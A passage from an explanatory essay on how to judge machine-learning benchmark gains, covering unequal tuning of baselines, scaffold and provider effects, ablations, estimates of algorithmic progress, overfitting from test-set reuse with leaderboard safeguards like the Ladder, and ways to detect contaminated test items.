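where $D$ is the amount of training data, and calculated how much data AdamW would need to match each rival. If a rival reaches a certain loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 14 billion, the speed-up is 1.4.

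That was about the largest speed-up they found. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the speed-up fell to 1.1 times, and the average score on ten benchmarks did not improve. AdamW scored 67.15 and Muon, one of its strongest rivals, scored 66.98.

Wen and colleagues also show why using identical settings for both methods is unfair. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, works best at about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value puts at least one at a disadvantage. Comparisons partway through training can also mislead, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which can reverse the ranking of two optimizers.

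Poor tuning can also hide a real gain. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used theory to work out how the settings of Muon and two similar optimizers should change as models grow. With these rules, the speed-up stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but it quickly disappeared when the settings were scaled incorrectly.

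This casts some doubt on the figure of 1.1. Wen and colleagues predicted the settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and they describe a full search at that size only for AdamW. Small errors matter a great deal here because loss falls so slowly as computing power grows. If loss is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is computing power, then

$$\frac{dC}{C} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\frac{dL}{L}.$$

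Qiu and colleagues note that $\alpha$ may be as low as 0.05, in which case a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in computing power. A small tuning error could therefore create or remove the entire speed-up. There is strong evidence that the apparent doubling of speed came mostly from weak baselines, but it is unclear how much of the smaller advantage persists in large models.

### Scaffolds, prompts and providers

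Many of the choices that affect a language model's score are made after training. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix, by up to 11 percentage points, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A team that introduces a new model with a new scaffold could easily gain 3 points from the scaffold alone.

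The effect of a prompt can be smaller than it looks. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the set-up stayed the same. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* repeated the range without this caveat.

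Epoch AI found that benchmark scores for open models depended most on the provider, the company that hosts a model and sells access to it. According to The Decoder's reading of Epoch AI's chart, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some providers and below 40% with others. Some providers cut answers short or returned errors when they received too many requests. Epoch AI normally avoids counting errors that persist after retries as wrong answers, but it did so in this experiment, so part of the spread reflects unreliable service. An evaluator who did not inspect the failures could mistake that part for a difference between models.

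The machines that run a test can also affect the score. Anthropic ran a benchmark of computer tasks under six resource configurations because a strict memory limit can stop a program that would otherwise have succeeded. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems in one evaluation because of infrastructure problems. In the invented example, leaving out 23 items that the old method fails would raise its score from 70% to 73.4% without any improvement in the method.

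Developers who may write their own prompts can also gain points by choosing favorable ones. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models on 11 datasets, with about 40 plausible prompts for each. Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. One model could rise from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six could come first if it used its best prompts and the others used their worst.

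The second result is an upper bound for public leaderboards, where developers set only their own prompts. It is closer to what can happen in a paper when one team chooses the prompts for every system. Most of the models' published scores were above the median for plausible prompts, but some were far below it, so default prompts do not always inflate a model's score. The study covered only small models, and larger ones may be less sensitive to the choice of prompt. A fair test could use several prompts for every model, or let each developer try the same number of prompts and choose one using validation data.

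The old and new methods should also get equal computing power during the test. If the new method answers each question five times and submits the most common answer, the old method should do the same.

Which conditions to hold fixed depends on the claim. Researchers who claim a better model should test both models with the same standard scaffold, and those who claim a better scaffold should keep the model fixed. Epoch AI points out that a standard scaffold may understate what the best models can do, so evaluators who want to know the limits of current systems have good reason to use each developer's own product. This is a legitimate way to compare products, but it gives little evidence of why one scored higher.

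### Removing parts one at a time

An ablation removes one part of a system and measures how much the score falls. Suppose that the new method in the invented example adds both a new training idea and cleaner data, and that its developers test every combination:

| | Original data | Cleaner data |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new idea | 70% | 72% |
| With the new idea | 72% | 73% |

Suppose developers add two parts to an old method and its score rises by 3 points. Either part alone would raise the score by 2 points, but removing either from the full system lowers it by only 1, because each part fixes some errors that the other would also fix. Adding up the gains from each part alone therefore gives 4 points, and adding up the losses from each removal gives 2. Testing every combination shows the overlap, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional part.

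The reduced versions in an ablation also need tuning, because settings chosen for the full system may not suit them and the comparison would then be another case of unequal tuning. Ablations also tend to involve small differences. At the example's rate of disagreement between methods, detecting a 1-point contribution would take about 12,000 items, so an ablation on 500 items can identify only large contributions.

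In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran ablations on changes that researchers had made to language models over the years. They trained small models with and without the changes, and measured how much computing power each one saved. The savings overlapped a great deal. Multiplying the individual savings would give a total factor of 21.7, but combining all the changes actually saved a factor of 7.9.

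### How much of the field's progress comes from ideas?

Researchers can use the same measure to compare the gain from a new idea with the gain from more computing power. If the old method would need 1.5 times its computing power to reach 73%, the new idea is worth a 1.5-fold increase in computing power. For the whole field, researchers can measure how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls from year to year. They call this fall algorithmic progress.

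In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how quickly better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. They used more than 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023, all on two standard collections of text, and fitted a formula that separates the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better algorithms. The computing power required halved about every 8 months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly factors between 5.3 and 1.8. Over the whole period, added computing power contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

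Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 38 benchmarks instead. Few models have taken all of them, so the researchers placed 179 models on one scale by assuming that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big).$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on it rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. They then estimated that the computing power needed for a given capability was falling by a factor of about 6 a year. Direct observations of this factor ranged from 2 to 400.

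The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computing power needed to match a capability that an earlier model had.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Accuracy in predicting text | About 3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability inferred from 38 benchmarks | About 6 |
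| MIRI | A capability that an earlier model had reached | 16 (median) to 60 (headline) |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A small model can learn from the answers of a larger one, and its developers may have trained it to do well on the benchmarks. Both would make catch-up look fast without reducing the computing power needed to reach a capability for the first time. The MIRI author forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, so even the high estimate is compatible with the low ones.

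Estimates of how much computing power later methods save also depend on the performance target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that an earlier estimate for image recognition could change about tenfold depending on whether the target was easy or difficult. Early methods can reach an easy target with a little more computing power, so later methods save less.

Another difficulty is that the data come from models that companies and universities happened to train. If developers with better algorithms also tend to use more or less computing power than others in the same year, the formula's estimate of how much each contributed will be biased. Gundlach and colleagues cite a calculation that correcting for this bias could reduce the 2012–2023 estimate by about a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of the estimated progress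 may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

Agreement between estimates is less reassuring when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists estimates of three different quantities that all happen to be a factor of 3 to 4 a year: the 2024 estimate from text prediction, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate from the falling price of using open models.

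### When an idea needs scale

Most of these calculations assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing power for small and large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the usual model as $C = A \cdot T$, where $C$ is capability, $T$ is training computing power and $A$ is the quality of the algorithms. Researchers observe $C$ and $T$, then calculate $A$ as the remainder, much as economists calculate productivity from output and inputs.

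But suppose that the truth is closer to

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T,$$

so that good algorithms help only when there is enough computing power to use them. Let $A$ be 100 throughout. With $T = 10$, capability is 100 and the remainder $C/T$ is 10. With $T = 100$, capability is 10,000 and the remainder is 100. The usual calculation would find a tenfold improvement in algorithms even though nobody had a new idea.

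Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that something like this happened. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023, but their ablations on small models accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and adding estimates from other papers still left the total below 100-fold. They also compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Their results give a total gain of 3,360-fold when extended to 2023 training budgets. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale so that gains that multiply can be added.

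The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but its efficiency advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at 2 times.

The 88% figure depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. It also depends on the LSTM being well tuned. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they found very little research on scaling LSTMs and that better settings might narrow the gap. If so, a weak baseline would have affected an estimate for the whole field.

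*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the finding but explains it differently. Computing power was growing quickly, so researchers had good reason to look for ideas that work at large scale. If it had grown more slowly, they might have found more ideas that help small models, and progress would not necessarily have stopped.

Comparing a new method with a baseline at only one scale can understate or overstate its advantage. An idea like the transformer would look modest in a small experiment, while an optimizer's advantage might shrink as the model grows. Researchers can check by running both methods at several scales, tuning both at each scale, and seeing whether the gap widens or narrows.

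## Checking for overfitting from repeated use of the test set

The margin of error for the 3-point gain assumed that the researchers tested one new method. Suppose instead that they ran 20 variants of it on the 500 test items and reported the best, and that none of the variants is really any better than the old method. Each variant's measured gain has a standard error of about 1.73 points, and the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87. If the variants' errors are independent, the best one will therefore appear to gain

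$$1.87 \times 1.73 \approx 3.2 \text{ points},$$

which is more than the 3 points in the example.

Unlike the gain from unequal tuning, this one would disappear on new items, because the best variant was only the luckiest.

Choosing the variant on a validation set would prevent this, but many researchers don't. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists well-known projects that tuned and reported results on the same data, often because the benchmark's organisers keep the official test labels secret. For example, the developers of the language model BERT restarted training several times on the smaller tasks and kept the model that did best on the development set.

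### A bound for systems fixed in advance

How far can luck carry the best of many systems? For one system that nobody chose with the help of the test items, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured error $\hat{R}$ is more than $\varepsilon$ away from the expected error $R$:

$$P\big(|\hat{R} - R| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $k$ systems, the probability that at least one score is this far off cannot exceed the sum of the $k$ separate probabilities, $2ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This step is called the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

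$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $k$ scores are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. For 500 items and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound grows slowly:

| Systems fixed in advance | Largest error, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.2 |

With 50,000 items, the size of ImageNet's validation set, each figure is ten times smaller. The bound is conservative, since the usual margin of error for a single score in the example is only 4 points. But it shows that testing many systems has a limited effect on the reliability of the scores, as long as the researchers choose the systems before they see any scores.

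### When earlier scores guide later choices

Researchers usually look at the scores, keep what worked and design the next system accordingly, rather than testing a fixed list of systems. The final system therefore depends on the test items, and the bound no longer applies to it. Adaptive overfitting is the inflation in a score that occurs because earlier scores on the same data shaped later choices.

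Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give an attack that shows how bad this can get. Take a test of 500 true-or-false questions and an attacker who knows nothing about the subject:

1. The attacker fills in 1,000 answer sheets at random and submits them all.
2. About half of them score above 50% by luck, and the attacker keeps those.
3. For each question, the attacker takes the majority answer among the sheets kept.

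Sheets that scored above 50% agree with the hidden answers about 1.8 points more often than chance, on average. The majority vote combines these small advantages into a sheet that scores about 79%. That sheet would score 50% on new questions, so the error is 29 points, compared with a bound of 10.3 points for a thousand systems fixed in advance. In general, the attack inflates the score by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, whereas the error for fixed systems grows only like $\sqrt{\ln(k)/n}$.

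The union bound fails here because it counts too few systems. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) counts every system the researcher might have ended up with. A score on $n$ items can take $n+1$ values, and each value might lead to a different next system, so after $k$ rounds there are up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$ possibilities. With 500 items and only 20 rounds, using that number in the bound gives an error of about 35 points instead of 8.2.

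Ordinary research on benchmarks such as ImageNet routinely leaks information about the test set, though more mildly than submitting random guesses would. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) describe how teams borrow designs and code from published work, so each new model inherits some information about the test set from earlier models.

### Leaderboards that reveal less

One remedy is to limit what each score reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a reusable holdout, which they call Thresholdout. A gatekeeper keeps the holdout set (here, the test items) secret and handles each submission as follows:

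1. Compute the system's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two are closer than a threshold, which includes some random noise, return the training accuracy. The researcher learns almost nothing about the holdout items.
3. Otherwise return the holdout accuracy with noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, the gatekeeper stops answering.

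The noise hides the influence of any single item, so attacks like the majority vote are much less effective. In the worst case, mechanisms of this kind can answer quadratically more queries than a leaderboard that shows exact scores. But large neural networks often get nearly every training item right, so their training and holdout accuracies would differ on almost every submission and soon use up the budget. The gatekeeper could avoid this by comparing holdout accuracy with accuracy on a separate validation set.

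Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler, and was designed for competitions:

1. Compute the submission's score on the hidden items.
2. If it beats the participant's best score so far by more than a margin, publish the new score, rounded, as the new best.
3. Otherwise show the old best again.

With a margin of 2 points, the published score can rise at most 50 times, however many systems someone submits. This leaves far fewer possible histories, so the union bound works again. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the best published score is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which barely grows with the number of submissions $k$. The drawback is that participants get no accurate score for submissions that fail to improve.

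A version of the Ladder without a fixed margin requires an improvement of one paired standard error. In the invented example that is about 1.7 points, so the Ladder would report 70% again for a variant scoring 71%, but would report the 73% method's score. This threshold corresponds to a significance level of roughly 0.15, so passing the Ladder is weak evidence that a gain is real.

Blum and Hardt tried their majority-vote attack on a simulated competition with 4,000 public labels. An ordinary leaderboard soon showed a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as the error from picking the best of the same number of random answer sheets. They also used the Ladder to recompute the leaderboard of a real contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, from 1,785 submissions, and the ranking hardly changed. The original ranking was not very informative,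 since the top entry was significantly better than only two of the next nine after correction for multiple tests.

The Ladder's guarantee weakens when one participant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed to maintain the guarantee then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Neither mechanism can protect a benchmark whose answers are public, because anyone can compute exact scores without submitting to the leaderboard.

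### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most benchmarks had no such protection, so by the late 2010s researchers had good reason to fear that years of reuse had made them unreliable. To check, Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and two colleagues built new test sets, starting with one for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small colour photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck".

CIFAR-10's photographs came from Tiny Images, a larger collection sorted by keyword. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) found the 25 most common keywords for each class and drew unused pictures from the same keywords in the same proportions. Matching the keywords mattered because the most common one for "airplane" was "stealth bomber". One researcher selected images, as students had done for the original dataset, and another checked the choices. The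 finished set had about 2,000 images, and the researchers ran no classifier on them until it was complete.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did the same for ImageNet. They took 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, and had paid online workers select those that showed the right object. Then they ran models from about a decade of research on both sets:

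| Benchmark | Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every model did worse on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and accuracy on the new test sets rose almost linearly with accuracy on the old ones. The slope was 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet, so each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one.

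### What the lower scores and stable rankings show

Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error into three parts. In the notation of the earlier sections,

$$\hat{R}_{\text{new}} - \hat{R}_{\text{old}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{old}} - \hat{R}_{\text{old}})}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}})}_{\text{different images}} + \underbrace{(\hat{R}_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}})}_{\text{chance}}.$$

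Here $R_{\text{old}}$ is the expected error on all images that the original procedure could have produced, and $R_{\text{new}}$ is the expected error on all images that the new procedure could have produced. With 10,000 images, chance can account for only about 1 point of the gap. The rest of the gap must come from adaptive overfitting or from a difference between the images.

Later models lost less accuracy on new images than earlier models did, and accuracy on those images kept rising. This is strong evidence that most of the progress was real. If overfitting had produced the progress, later models should have lost more, because their developers had seen more test scores. In the extreme case, accuracy on new images would have stopped rising years ago.

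The stable ranking of the models is weaker evidence that no overfitting took place. Recht and colleagues point out that overuse might have raised all the original scores by a similar amount, in which case every new score would be lower but the order would stay the same. The slope is also less decisive than it looks, because a harder test tends to lower weak models' scores by more points than strong models' scores, which start close to 100%. The stronger CIFAR-10 models tended to have larger proportional increases in error. The best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of the random-features model less than doubled.

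Recht and colleagues think a difference in the images best explains the drop. To see how much image selection matters, they built three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differ in the share of workers who selected each image as an example of its class.

| Version of the new set | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
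| At least 70% for every image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Most often selected images | 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of the collection procedure can therefore change accuracy by 14 points even when all the labels are correct. That makes their explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. The share for the original images was 71%, so the matched images were no harder by this measure, and Recht and colleagues could not explain why the models failed on them.

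The 73% is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on other images or questions, even ones carefully collected to be similar. The 3-point gain is more likely to carry over. But the straight line describes dozens of models across a wide range of accuracies, and models with similar scores can change order. On ImageNet, the top model on the old test set came third on the new one, and the model that had been fourth, 0.4 points behind the top, came first.

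Rankings can stay the same even when the data changes much more. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a dataset that Moritz Hardt's group built to match ImageNet in size and number of classes but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. Popular vision architectures ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets.

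### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle offers a cleaner test because it removes the difference between the images. The organisers usually split the hidden test data at random into a public part, which produces the scores participants see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. Any systematic gap between the two scores should come from overfitting to the public part. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), which started the theory of adaptive overfitting, cited Kaggle as clear evidence that such overfitting happens.

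Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, checked for this kind of overfitting in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They compared public and private scores for all submissions and then for the top 10%, where overfitting should be worst. They found little sign of overfitting overall. The evidence was less clear for the top submissions, but any effect was typically below 1 percentage point of accuracy.

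The earlier impression may have come from rankings. Participants often drop many places when the private results appear, but Roelofs and colleagues note that this also happens without overfitting when many entries have nearly the same score.

In one of the exceptions, a contest on decoding brain recordings, the organisers had split the data by person instead of at random. Other exceptions had tiny test sets, including one with 500 items, 400 public and 100 private. The invented benchmark is the same size, so the reassuring results from large contests may not apply to it. Kaggle participants also have a reason not to chase the public score, because they know a hidden set will decide the prize, whereas researchers publishing a paper seldom face a second test.

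### Tuning on the test set on purpose

These studies infer overfitting from the results of years of research, but Fregonara and colleagues produced it deliberately. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, trying 30 random settings in each run. They then compared the test scores of the setting that did best on validation data and the setting that did best on the test set.

Tuning on the test set raised scores by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller benchmark for recognising paraphrases. The effect on CIFAR-10 was small partly because the two methods of tuning gave the same score in 48% of runs, almost always because they picked the same setting. On MRPC they gave the same score in only 13% of runs. Similarly, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 60% of searches using validation data, continued tuning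 never led to a choice that did worse on new data than an earlier one.

The rankings barely changed when Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, and they argue that researchers should feel free to do this openly. But tuning only some of the models this way can change the ranking. In their results on MRPC, DeBERTa scored 86.2% and RoBERTa 86.0% when both were tuned on validation data, while RoBERTa scored 87.1% when tuned on the test set. A paper that tuned only RoBERTa on the test set would have put the weaker model ahead by 0.9 points.

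The experiment also covers only single searches with randomly drawn settings. Overfitting could be worse when a researcher studies each result before choosing the next setting, or when a whole field builds on the best-scoring methods for ten years.

### Why there is so little overfitting

Mania and colleagues suggest that one explanation is that the models people test are very similar. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if models with the same accuracies made their mistakes independently.

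Similar models share their luck, so picking the best of them gains less. If 20 equally good variants agree with one another on a share $\eta$ of the items, the expected gain from picking the best is roughly

$$1.87\sqrt{\frac{1-\eta}{2n}}.$$

In the invented example, this is 2.3 points if the variants agree on 85% of the items and 1.3 points if they agree on 95%. The figure of 3.2 points at the start of this section came from assuming independent errors, which is too pessimistic for variants of one method.

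For ImageNet, Mania and colleagues calculate that the ordinary union bound already allows about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, to be tested with every score within 1 point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity between models multiplies this number by four. That improvement is modest given how quickly the number of possible models grows when researchers use earlier scores to choose later ones. They reach 100 million models only by also assuming that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, which they acknowledge is not exactly true.

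Arora and Zhang look at the length of the instructions for building a model. Instructions of $b$ bits can describe at most $2^b$ models, so the union bound applies with $k = 2^b$, however many scores the researchers saw. The number of parameters doesn't matter, because training computes their values from public data and a random start.

The description has to make sense to an imaginary referee who knew everything about the field when the test set was created but has learned nothing since. "Train with momentum 0.9" is fine because momentum predates the test set. "Use batch normalization" needs a full explanation, since the technique came later and may have become popular because it raised scores on this test set.

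"Rip van Winkle's Razor" bounds overfitting by the length of the description that an expert referee would need to rebuild a model, if the referee knew nothing of research done since the test set was created. The paper estimates that ResNet-152 would take 426 to 1,032 bits, depending on how one measures English text and whether AlexNet counts as prior knowledge. The model's measured top-5 error on ImageNet was 4.49%, and the bound puts its true error below 7.4% with the shortest description and below 9.5% with the longest. This rules out a collapse in accuracy on new images, which older bounds for adaptive choices could not do. The bound still allows several points of overfitting, so it can't confirm a 3-point gain.

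The two explanations are compatible, and neither has been shown to account for the whole effect. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) later tested the short-description explanation on AI research agents. Blum and Hardt add that researchers who react only to clear improvements over the best earlier result in effect follow the Ladder without knowing it.

### When the protection fails

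The majority-vote attack succeeds because it has neither property. Random answer sheets agree only half the time, and describing the final sheet means recording which of the 1,000 sheets the attacker kept, which takes about one bit per sheet. Real projects become more like this attack when they combine many submissions according to their test scores, write special rules for individual items, or pick the best of many random seeds. Picking a seed this way makes it part of the description, and Arora and Zhang count a method as reproducible only if it works for most random starts.

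A small test set gives weaker protection against overfitting, even when researchers work honestly. With 500 items, a 426-bit description gives a bound of about 55 points, which is too loose to be useful. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) argue in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that overfitting is harder when each question has many possible answers, so a true-or-false benchmark would be easier to overfit than ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Arora and Zhang object that the result concerns an unnatural data distribution and may not carry over to real benchmarks.

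All of this also assumes that information about the test set reaches developers only through scores. If the answers are in the training data, a model can score highly on the test without repeated testing.

In the invented example, a reader would need to know how many variants the developers ran on the 500 items and whether those scores influenced what they tried next. If they ran only the final method, the margin of error from the earlier section still applies. If they ran dozens and kept no record, the safest check is a fresh test set of about 1,300 items, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gain. The new set stops being fresh once its scores start to guide development. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, therefore advises organisers of repeated contests to keep several test sets in reserve and turn each one into a validation set after use.

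## Checking for leaked answers, test-specific training and faulty items

Developers who run their final method on the test set only once can still report a misleading gain. The model's training data may contain test items or answers, a problem researchers call contamination. It may instead contain material that resembles the test, such as thousands of similar exam questions. The benchmark may also score some items wrongly, rejecting correct answers or accepting incorrect ones.

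### How each fault changes a score and a gain

Suppose the old method in the invented example can really solve 70% of items like these and the new one 73%, and that a fault affects a random 50 of the 500 items. A model always solves an item whose answer it has memorised.

| Fault in 50 of the 500 items | Old method | New method | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 73.0% | 3.0 points |
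| Both methods have memorised the answers | 73.0% | 75.7% | 2.7 points |
| Only the new method has memorised the answers | 70.0% | 75.7% | 5.7 points |
| The tests reject every ordinary correct answer | 63.0% | 65.7% | 2.7 points |
| The tests reject ordinary correct answers, and only the new method has memorised the official ones | 63.0% | 75.7% | 12.7 points |

A fault that affects both methods equally changes their scores a lot but hardly changes the gain. If results on a share $\lambda$ of the items no longer depend on ability, the gain shrinks to $(1-\lambda)$ times its true size. Tests that accept any answer have the same effect as answers that both methods have memorised.

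The gain becomes seriously misleading when one method has memorised more than the other. If two methods are equally good but one of them has memorised 50 leaked answers, those answers could produce the whole 3-point gain, because a 70% method would otherwise have missed 15 of those items. In the last row, the tests require something that isn't in the question, such as a particular function name, so only a model that has seen the official solution can pass.

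Training on material similar to the test is a different problem because the improvement is partly real. As with unequal tuning, a fresh test set would confirm the gain, but the old method might have improved just as much with the same training.

### Ways to detect leaked items

Developers can compare their training data with the test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and overlap in meaning. It compared only the task descriptions, so it could have missed a training task that contained a test answer under a different description.

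Exact matching alone misses many kinds of leak. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites work showing that paraphrased test items can get past it, and that items can leak through datasets derived from a benchmark. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds other sources of leaks, including fragments of solutions, online discussions and text generated by other models. Reusing old questions increases the risk, and Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed took data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Outsiders usually can't search for overlap because few developers publish their training data.

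Outsiders can ask a model to recite an item from its identifier. If the model reproduces an arbitrary detail exactly, that is strong evidence that the item was in its training data. Failure proves little, since a model may benefit from a text that it can't reproduce on request. Partial recall is also hard to interpret. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models could name the file that needed fixing up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The models also succeeded up to 53% of the time for files outside the benchmark, so much of the apparent recall may have been good guessing.

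Another check compares a model's solutions with the official ones. In *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, 44 of 204 successful fixes shared no line with the official fix. Of another 155 that researchers could compare in detail, 38 were logically equivalent to the official fix. The evidence against memorisation is mild, because a model could remember where the bug is and still write its own fix. A matching fix doesn't prove memorisation either, since two programmers working independently may write the same short fix.

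Items written after a model's training ended can't have leaked into its training data, though they may closely resemble older ones. A comparison of two models needs items written after both models' training ended. If the items are newer only than the old model, the answers may have been in the new model's training data. Lower scores on recent items than on older ones don't prove contamination, because the recent items may be harder.

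Evaluators can also rewrite old items, but the result depends on what they change. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Schrödinger's Code Repository*) reworded the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, and two of three models scored exactly the same while the third lost 2 points. All three lost 6.0 to 7.4 points when the researchers changed the names of files and functions in the code. Rewording the reports alone would have revealed almost no sign of memorisation.

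Song and colleagues went further by damaging the questions. They had copies of a model delete parts of each question, rewrite it and add irrelevant material, then had the same model answer the combined versions. Several models scored higher this way than when a single copy passed on the full question. Song and colleagues think the fragments prompted the models to recall leaked material. But several copies worked on each damaged question and only one on each intact question, so the extra processing may also have helped. They used only 100 questions, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

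A leak matters less to a comparison when both methods use the same underlying model. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it classified as contaminated and measured how much leading submissions' success rates fell. On Multi-SWE-bench, the relative drop differed by at most 3.3% between scaffolds that used the same model. *The Recall Trap* (2026) compared ways to select which code to show a model, and tested whether memorisation explained the advantage of one of them. If it did, the advantage should have been larger for popular software projects, which probably appear more often in training data. The correlation between popularity and the advantage was only about 0.12, and the advantage was still 3.4 to 6.4 points in the less popular half. Every project in the benchmark is fairly popular, though, so some contamination could affect all of them.

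### GSM1k: new problems to match an old test

The most direct check is to write new items that match the old ones. OpenAI released GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems, in 2021. By April 2024 the top models scored over 95%, and people suspected that some had memorised it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) therefore commissioned more than 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

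People wrote all the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K examples and had to write a problem with a given number of steps. A second person then solved the problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. They also removed problems so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

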